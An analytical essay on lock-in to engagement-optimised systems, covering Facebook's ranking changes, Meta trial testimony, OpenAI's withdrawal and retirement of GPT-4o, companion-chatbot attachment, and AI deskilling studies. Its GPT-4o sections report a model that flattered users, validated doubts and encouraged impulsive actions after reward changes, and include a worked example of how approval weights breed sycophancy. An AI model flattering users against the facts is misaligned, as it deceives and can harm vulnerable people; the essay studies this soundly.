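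Facebook also adjusted individual weights. Every emoji reaction, including "angry", started at five times the value of a like. During 2020 Facebook cut "angry" to 1.5 points, then planned to cut it to zero from October. The team had considered half a point instead of zero, and asked the communications department which value would be easier to defend in public.

### Facebook's defence and its retreat on politics

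Facebook denied causing society's divisions, and its spokesman Andy Stone said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to track these down. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because earlier rankings had also counted likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested it three times on a subset of users before launch. Stone is probably right about the origin of the divisions, but the parties had made the narrower complaint that the ranking had changed what they posted. That could be true whatever had divided their voters.

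Facebook later moved away from engagement in ranking political posts. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the first tests in February 2021 in *Political Content in Feeds*, a post the company kept updating until 2025. By August 2021, Facebook was testing a ranking that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share a political post, and more to how likely they were to give negative feedback. In surveys, people who had this version said they saw less of the content they didn't find valuable. Facebook adopted this ranking worldwide in July 2022. In April 2023, it reported that it was giving more weight to what users had described in surveys as informative or worth their time.

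Here Facebook adapted its ranking system in response to complaints from users and from critics, who had attacked the company over its role in the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. But political content made up only about 3% of what people saw, so Facebook could change its ranking without putting much of its business at risk.

Even this small change had drawbacks. A Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Social Media Today, found that high-quality publishers such as Fox News and CNN lost more views than outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. These effects may have come partly from a temporary mismatch, as in the game, and partly from a lasting fault in the new ranking. A few months of data aren't enough to tell the two apart.

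Meta has since loosened the restriction. In September 2024, users could change a setting to see more political posts than the default allowed. After Meta announced a new approach in January 2025, users had to change the default setting to see fewer.

### What the 2026 trials added

The trials of 2026 were mostly about Instagram, which Meta also owns, and the time teenagers spend on it. They matter here because witnesses described under oath how Meta decided whether to accept a loss of engagement.

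In Los Angeles in February, a plaintiff's lawyer confronted Zuckerberg with a 2016 email about raising the time people spent on the company's apps by 12% over three years, according to Good Morning America. Zuckerberg replied that the company had since changed such goals. *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports his view that teams should aim for usefulness, because people use valuable things more.

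Some later documents fit this account poorly. The Daily Journal reported that the lawyer showed jurors "milestones" in which Instagram's daily use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, though Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's interpretation of them. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, quotes a 2022 performance review in which Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, described his primary goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

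According to MLex (2026), a Meta executive told a jury in Tennessee that Instagram doesn't optimise for time spent, because doing so would make its advertisements less lucrative. This doesn't necessarily contradict the documents, since managers can judge an app by how long people use it while its algorithm maximises something else.

The most specific testimony came in August from George Volichenko, who had worked as a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023. He testified in Oakland, where four states accused Meta of misleading the public about features the states considered addictive. His team handled Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling after a set time, and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. At first, teenagers had to find these settings and switch them on themselves.

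Few people used Instagram's Take a Break (1.8%) or Quiet Mode (8.7%), according to internal documents cited in an AFP report published by eNCA, *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026). Fewer than 0.165% of teenagers switched on Take a Break and then took the break, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* (2026).

Volichenko's team wanted Instagram to switch the tools on by default. Team members thought it unrealistic to ask for this for all teenagers, so they proposed it only for 13-year-olds who were just joining. Leadership didn't approve that either, MLex reported from the courtroom. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko testified, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*. These metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's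 products. He said that default settings would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement, and that several levels of managers would have had to report and explain the decline. A company can therefore reject a change that causes a loss it could easily absorb, if no manager wants to report that loss.

This also helps explain why managers accepted the weak versions of the tools. Very few teenagers used a reminder that they had to switch on themselves, so it could do little to reduce the time teenagers spent on the app. If managers reject every protection that noticeably lowers engagement, those they accept will tend to be ones few people use.

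The prospect of keeping users for many years seems to explain the refusal better than advertising to teenagers does. Zuckerberg testified that teen use brings in less than 1% of revenue. According to a 2018 market analysis, people who had joined Facebook at 11 were nearly four times as likely to stay in the long term as people who had joined at 20. Zuckerberg said that the lawyer had misconstrued this document. But if the pattern also holds for Instagram, Meta could lose many years of later use from a setting that weakens a 13-year-old's habit.

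Volichenko conceded to Meta's lawyer that even the low rate meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and he declined to call the company's communication about Take a Break a sham. Mosseri said the numbers were low because "most teens didn't want it," The Jerusalem Post reported.

Late in 2024, after the states had sued, Meta switched on Take a Break and a night-time tool by default for teenagers. It said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions. Under-16s need a parent's consent to turn the restrictions off, so that figure doesn't prove Mosseri wrong about what teenagers want. They can also swipe the break reminder away, according to The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff*. Instagram had 2 billion daily users by July 2026, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The new defaults evidently didn't ruin it, although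 the time teenagers spend there could have fallen a lot without showing in a worldwide total.

Adult users adapt to the ranking too. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), Larry Magid, a safety advocate who advises Meta, says he switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back. He had used Facebook for many years, so his habits and list of contacts may have suited a feed sorted by an algorithm, though chronological feeds may also simply be duller.

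### What memos and testimony can't settle

The best-supported claim is that publishers and parties adapted to the ranking. Facebook's researchers heard much the same account from parties in several countries, and Peretti, who was in a different business, gave a similar one. The documents contain no comparison with what would have happened if Facebook had kept the old ranking. For example, one research firm found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about social and political debate increased by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017. Facebook introduced MSI in the middle of that period, so the total doesn't show how much of the increase MSI caused.

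The available documents are also a selection. Haugen chose what to disclose, journalists chose what to report, and the lawyers in the trials looked for passages that would help their clients. Refused proposals make better evidence and better news than accepted ones, so they are probably overrepresented in the public record. Some of the evidence is second-hand. Stepanov's memo is her summary of what Zuckerberg said in a meeting, and Volichenko was describing decisions that more senior people had made. The Oakland trial, where he testified, settled before the jury reached a verdict.

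The fact that Meta wanted engagement also proves little. *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026) quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who said that this was not in dispute and that the plaintiffs had to show much more, including that Meta's efforts had caused their injuries. The jury in that trial found Meta liable for harm to one young woman, but it did not decide how hard it would have been for the company to change.

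Judging whether Facebook was locked in requires knowing how much it stood to lose by changing alone. The memos and testimony show that managers expected a loss and didn't want it, but not how large it would have been or whether it would have lasted once publishers, parties and users had adjusted to a different ranking. This evidence therefore can't establish whether Meta was unable to change or merely unwilling.

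## Chatbots whose users resist a safer version

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has twice taken a model, GPT-4o, away from users who were attached to it. Its removal shows more directly than Facebook's memos what a company loses by changing alone. The main harm here is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them against the facts. Many users like this, at least at first, so a company that trains its chatbot on their reactions can make it more sycophantic.

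### How user feedback can produce flattery

Developers refine a language model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the developer's reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. One signal may measure accuracy and another how much users like the answer.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the total score and accuracy the rest, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The two answers tie when approval makes up one third, so a fairly small change in the weights can reverse which answer the model learns to give.

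The mix of users giving ratings can change too. People who dislike flattery may leave, and those who enjoy it may talk to the chatbot more and rate more of its answers. Suppose this lowers average approval to 4 for the candid answer and raises it to 10 for the flattering one. The flattering answer now scores higher overall once approval makes up more than a quarter of the total. A company that had kept approval's weight at 30% would have begun to train its chatbot to flatter without changing anything itself. If it later corrected the model, the change would affect the users who liked the old behaviour most. Some of them would leave, and those who relied on the chatbot for comfort could be distressed.

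OpenAI relied heavily on such feedback. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on comparisons in which users chose the better of two responses. ChatGPT showed users millions of these comparisons a day. Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science or reasoning. But GPT-4o was so successful with users that engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

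### The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

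OpenAI had tested the update before launch, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily. A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the new version prolonged conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. By then the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success,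 and it outweighed the team's objection.

Once everybody had the update, many users mocked it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and the next day began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It could withdraw the update easily partly because users had had it for only a few days, too short for many of them to form habits around it.

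But the rollback didn't solve the whole problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among those that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. This version was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. A developer that returns to an older model to remove a harmful trait also loses whatever else has improved since, and this loss grows with each update.

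The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Case reports can't show how many of these crises would have happened without ChatGPT, but they are a serious reason to want a less agreeable chatbot.

### The removal of GPT-4o and its return

OpenAI released such a model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI made it the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period, but soon restored it for paying users, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025). On 8 August Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again,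 but users of the free version did not get it back. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person had used it as a "partner in my creative business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. But they help explain the anger, because the posts that contained the most direct complaints about losing a choice were also more likely to mention users' rights.

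It is unclear how much the protest cost OpenAI. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, but Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that usage had risen since the launch of GPT-5. These accounts can both be true, since a few thousand cancellations would barely change ChatGPT's total usage. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and described users' attachment as "different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technologies.

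GPT-4o may have helped to write the appeals for its own return. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) shows that an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said many of the private messages he received were clearly written by GPT-4o, and that another poster disputed this. If roon was right, the model didn't need any wish to survive, because people who were used to writing with it would naturally have asked it to draft their complaints.

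### Growth targets after the safer model

In October 2025, about two months after the launch of GPT-5, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about this. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again.

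OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong said the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People do return to useful tools, but the sycophantic April update also did well on return visits, so that measure can't distinguish a helpful chatbot from a flattering one.

The reporting doesn't show that OpenAI removed a particular safeguard to reach the 5% goal. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update of 3 October that trained GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, and a new rule later that month against language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance. In January 2026, however, the company gave GPT-5.2 a more conversational default personality. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, but approval ratings reward both traits, so a developer who uses them to make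 a model warmer may also make it more sycophantic.

### Replika's users and the loss of a companion

The makers of Replika, an app for creating AI friends and partners, had faced a similar revolt in early 2023, when they removed erotic role-play. Lai summarises a case study in which users experienced the change as equivalent to their companion's death. They also felt betrayed, and came to see the change as an ethical breach, while the company treated it as a product update. That March, the company partly gave way by letting people who had joined before February return to the older version.

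Replika restored the old behaviour only for existing users, and OpenAI restored it only for paying users. This calmed some of the people who had most to lose and kept most newcomers from becoming dependent on it.

What users lose also depends on how they understand the companion. Lai describes research by Banks on the closure of another companion app, Soulmate. Some users thought of their companion as a persona they could take elsewhere, and tried to recreate it on another service. Others felt it was bound to the app and mourned it as dead. Someone in the first group would probably lose much less by leaving than someone in the second, even if both had spent the same number of hours with the chatbot.

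### What studies of emotional reliance have found

Distress after a removal shows that people were attached, but not that the attachment had been bad for them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. The trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

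Within the chatbot group, people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers could not randomly assign people to see the chatbot as human.

The null result is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots quickly hook whoever tries them. But if the groups were about equal in size, the trial had roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller one. Three weeks may also be too short to see an effect. Skjuve and colleagues studied 25 Replika users over 12 weeks and found that relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually and developed very differently from one user to another.

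Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a larger study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that talking to the chatbot by voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. However, participants could choose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more.

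OpenAI has also estimated how common strong attachment is. After releasing GPT-5, it analysed a sample of conversations and found signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of ChatGPT users. It also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be equivalent to 560,000 people. On that basis, 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

Strong attachment can also fade while the chatbot is still available. FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) summarises the story of Ayrin, who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT persona. By the end of March 2025 she was barely using the service and had developed feelings for a man she had recently befriended. OpenAI had also updated ChatGPT to improve engagement, which changed its responses and may have helped to put her off. She was still paying $200 a month, so subscription revenue would not have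 shown that she had almost stopped using the service.

### The users' own case

Many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back said it had done them good. One user, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, said it had helped them through anxiety and depression, and wrote, "It had this warmth and understanding that felt... human." Another, whose comment Willison reproduced, used GPT-4o for creative work and role-play and said that GPT-5 affected their ability to work as before.

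For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said that no alternative was equivalent. These shares are approximate because Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. Still, many users seem to have had more specific reasons for keeping GPT-4o than being used to hearing praise.

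Some of the objections concerned the way OpenAI made the change. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison relayed, agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but pointed out that people who already relied on the model for this could suffer from suddenly losing it. A user in Lai's sample wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." That argument has some force for adults who rely on a chatbot without apparent harm, and a company that encouraged the reliance can't fairly treat their distress as only their problem.

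*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of what the newer models could do. It also relays a researcher's warning that an attachment strong enough to make users oppose a model's retirement is itself a safety concern. The first claim is too sweeping, because some protesters had lost a way of working they had built up over months. The warning is more persuasive, because users can tell whether a chatbot made them feel less alone more easily than they can notice that it has been confirming a false belief.

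### What the retirement of GPT-4o shows

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and newer models offered more warmth and more ways to adjust their tone. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI did not bring the model back this time, and Wu found that protest posts peaked around the retirement and then gradually declined.

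OpenAI's 0.1% is a share of all users, although only paying users could select GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, it would be 2% of those who had the choice. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people, though OpenAI didn't publish a number.

OpenAI had also made GPT-4o less attractive to the people most attached to it. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Some users may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because it no longer reliably gave them what they wanted, though they were still attached to it. The share also excludes anyone who had already left ChatGPT.

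Even so, the retirement is good evidence that OpenAI was not tightly locked in to this model. Most users had lost GPT-4o in August 2025 and never regained it, and ChatGPT kept growing at first. The restoration then gave OpenAI six months to improve the replacements and let the number of dependent users shrink. The remaining users bore most of the burden. They received 15 days' notice, whereas OpenAI later gave 30 days to users of GPT-4.5 and 90 to users of another model, o3. They could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for software developers, but on 17 February the company removed the version that matched the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

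Retiring a model also leaves the training method in place. In March 2026 OpenAI updated a successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, to cut down on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe". It is unclear whether user feedback had produced these phrases, but a developer that rewards a model for return visits could easily get more of them. Giving up user feedback would remove a useful signal of errors, since OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company therefore has to keep learning from users' reactions while correcting for their taste for agreement. If it succeeds, it may lose some users to a more flattering competitor.

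## Organisations that lose the means to work without their AI systems

ChatGPT's users protested when OpenAI removed a model they liked, but most of them could still do their jobs without it. An organisation that has relied on an AI system for years may be unable to work without it.

An insurer might use an AI system to assess claims. Its experienced assessors get out of practice, and new ones may never learn to assess a claim unaided. Each assessor gets through more claims, so the insurer cuts jobs. It then rebuilds its procedures around the system's output, for example by tying payment limits to a risk score that only the system can calculate. After a few years, its case files may exist only in the system's own format, which neither people nor a rival system can easily use.

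Staff cuts and the loss of experienced staff both reduce how much work an organisation could do without AI. Suppose an insurer has 50 assessors who each handle 20 claims a week without AI, or 1,000 in total. With AI each can handle 40, so the insurer keeps only 25 assessors. If the system failed the next day, they could handle 500 claims. The insurer's fallback capacity, the share of its work it could still do without the system, would be 50%. Now suppose five experienced assessors leave each year and are replaced by people who could handle only 8 claims a week unaided. After two years, the 15 remaining veterans could handle 300 claims and the 10 newcomers 80, so fallback capacity would be 38%. The insurer would still be handling 1,000 claims a week with AI, so its ordinary figures wouldn't show the decline.

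The AI developer also comes to depend on the insurer for fees, for claims to train the model on, and for the corrections that assessors make. If the insurer left, the developer would be left with a model fitted to one company's forms and rules. The insurer usually depends more on the developer than the developer does on it, since a developer with thousands of customers can lose one without much harm. The corrections also become less useful as assessors lose skill, because people who can't spot an error can't correct it. The developer may then take the lack of corrections as a sign that the model is accurate.

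### Doctors who find fewer growths without AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025). The software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

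The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before the centres had any software, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the second period, they found them in 25.3% with the software on, about 3 percentage points more than with it off. A manager who looked only at the second period would see the benefit of the software but not the earlier, higher rate. If the fall in unassisted detection was real and AI caused it, the software was useful partly because it had made doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this effect could also have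 exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials, whose comparison groups may have included doctors already used to it.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall. The study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that a heavier workload could have left doctors more tired or short of time. The mix of patients may also have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and some other differences, but could not adjust for everything.

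The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. An unusually good three months would tend to be followed by a more ordinary three months with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the consequences for patients are uncertain.

Osmani also questioned whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) made a similar point in a letter to the journal. They called the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors spend less time practising what a tool does reliably and pay more attention to other parts of the job. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors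 replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

Whether people have lost a skill or changed a habit matters for lock-in, because a habit may be quick to reverse. A Norwegian trial gives some evidence that it is. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after it was gone. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, this final figure did not differ significantly from the first.

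The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think the loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. Their trial can't rule out a lasting loss, though. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly 5 percentage points, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted detection, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring. But the doctors may have improved with practice over the study's three years, regardless of the software's effect on their skill.

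There is little clinical evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study as direct evidence. Even if that study's result holds up, it concerns one-sided dependence rather than co-evolution, because nothing in the study suggests that the software adapted to the doctors.

### Programmers who learn with AI help

Experienced doctors have a skill to go back to, but people who learn a job with AI may never acquire one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask for help from an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everybody then took a quiz without AI.

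The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to catch the AI's mistakes.

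How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The four who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the average of the group without AI. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been keener to learn.

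In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. The participants were crowdworkers, and their wish to finish quickly may explain most of this. But an employer who asks staff to practise without AI could run into the same problem.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 55 computer science students. Those who used ChatGPT scored 89% on programming tasks, against 69% for those who had only web search. But they recalled less about the tasks, both straight afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT group had probably taken in less initially.

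Other studies have found no loss. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 69 young beginners learned Python over ten sessions. Those with an AI code generator did far better than the rest during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, and practically the same on a test without it. In another trial, students took a test without AI. Those who had used AI with a structured method of prompting did much better than those who had only lecture slides, and those who had used AI without guidance did about the same as the slides group.

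*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants. Learning with AI made no clear difference to exam results when students couldn't use AI in the exam (−0.06 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). When they could use it, they did better by 0.76 standard deviations. Learning with AI therefore doesn't reliably make students worse programmers. But a student who performs far better with AI and no better without it has more to lose if it becomes unavailable, and so does an employer who sets deadlines based on what that student can do with AI.

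Most of these experiments last hours or weeks, far shorter than a career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of letting AI replace practice improved more slowly, except for those who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Such contests may admit only people who have kept practising, or the prospect of a test without AI may give people a reason to keep practising. The second explanation would be useful to an employer, but the data are observational and can't separate the two.

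*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. Many workplaces make AI help as cheap and quick as possible, which is sensible for short-term output but may be bad for training.

No one knows yet how much of this is happening across the economy. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data that companies collect on AI use show how people apply the skills they already have, but not whether new people are acquiring them. Experiments can measure skill formation, but only on a small scale. An organisation could therefore go years without noticing that its juniors are not becoming seniors, as the insurer in the example did.

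### Hiring, where applicants and employers both use AI

Inside an organisation, managers can at least order staff to practise without AI. In hiring, applicants use AI to write more applications, and employers use AI to read them. These two sides adapt to each other, but they are strangers with partly opposed interests.

Suppose an employer gets 200 applications for a job and spends five minutes on each, which takes about 17 hours. Once applicants write with AI, it gets 1,000, which would take 83 hours to read, so it starts to screen with AI. An applicant who used to send 10 applications, at an hour each, now has about a fifth of the chance with each one and would have to send 50 to do as well as before. Writing those by hand would take 50 hours instead of 10. Because of each side's use of AI, the other side would now need about five times as many hours to do its work by hand, and perhaps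 nobody is better off than at the start.

In a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton found that those who got algorithmic help with the writing in their résumés were 8% more likely to be hired, and found no sign that employers were less satisfied with them. That is the gain when only some applicants have help. If everybody has it, much of the advantage may cancel out, but an applicant who gave it up alone would still fall behind.

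Galdin and Silbert, in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), studied cover letters on Freelancer.com. Employers used to be willing to pay considerably more for workers who had tailored their application to the job, presumably because this took effort, but this premium disappeared once language models arrived. In the economists' model of a market where written applications give no information about ability, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are simulated, but the harm is plausible because good applicants lose a way to show employers their ability.

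Employers and applicants may also adapt to each other's models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to rate résumés higher when they generated them. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Applicants who learned which model an employer used would have a strong reason to use it too.

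Hiring is closer to co-evolutionary lock-in than the colonoscopy case because employers and applicants both keep adjusting, and each has something to lose by stopping alone. But these studies measure the advantages of using AI and the damage to the signal, not what an employer would lose by stopping. An employer could ask for a short work sample or interview more people in person, which may be quite affordable for a firm that hires ten people a year.

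### Going back to people or changing supplier

The difficulty of leaving an AI system is easiest to judge when an organisation leaves one. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began to recruit people again.

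Klarna could reverse its decision fairly easily because many people can do customer service work after brief training, and it could hire them to restore the capacity it had given up. It also kept the assistant and added people for customers who wanted them, so it never had to find out whether it could manage without AI altogether. An organisation that had cut specialists with ten years of training might have found nobody to hire, particularly if its competitors had also stopped training them.

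Other organisations want to keep using AI but have to change supplier. In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic disputed the terms on which the military could use Claude, Anthropic's model. A customer can therefore face losing a system for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

Changing AI supplier is usually easier than having people do the work again, since staff can keep working in much the same way. The customer still has to rewrite instructions fitted to the old model, repeat its tests and security approvals, and move its records. Moving the records may be the hardest step if they exist only in the old supplier's format. The staff's lost skills don't matter much as long as another model can do the work, so an organisation can be able to leave any one supplier fairly easily and still be unable to work without AI.

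### AI developers and the pauses of 2026

If any organisations are locked in to AI systems, the companies that make them probably are. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, though it used its own models to estimate this.

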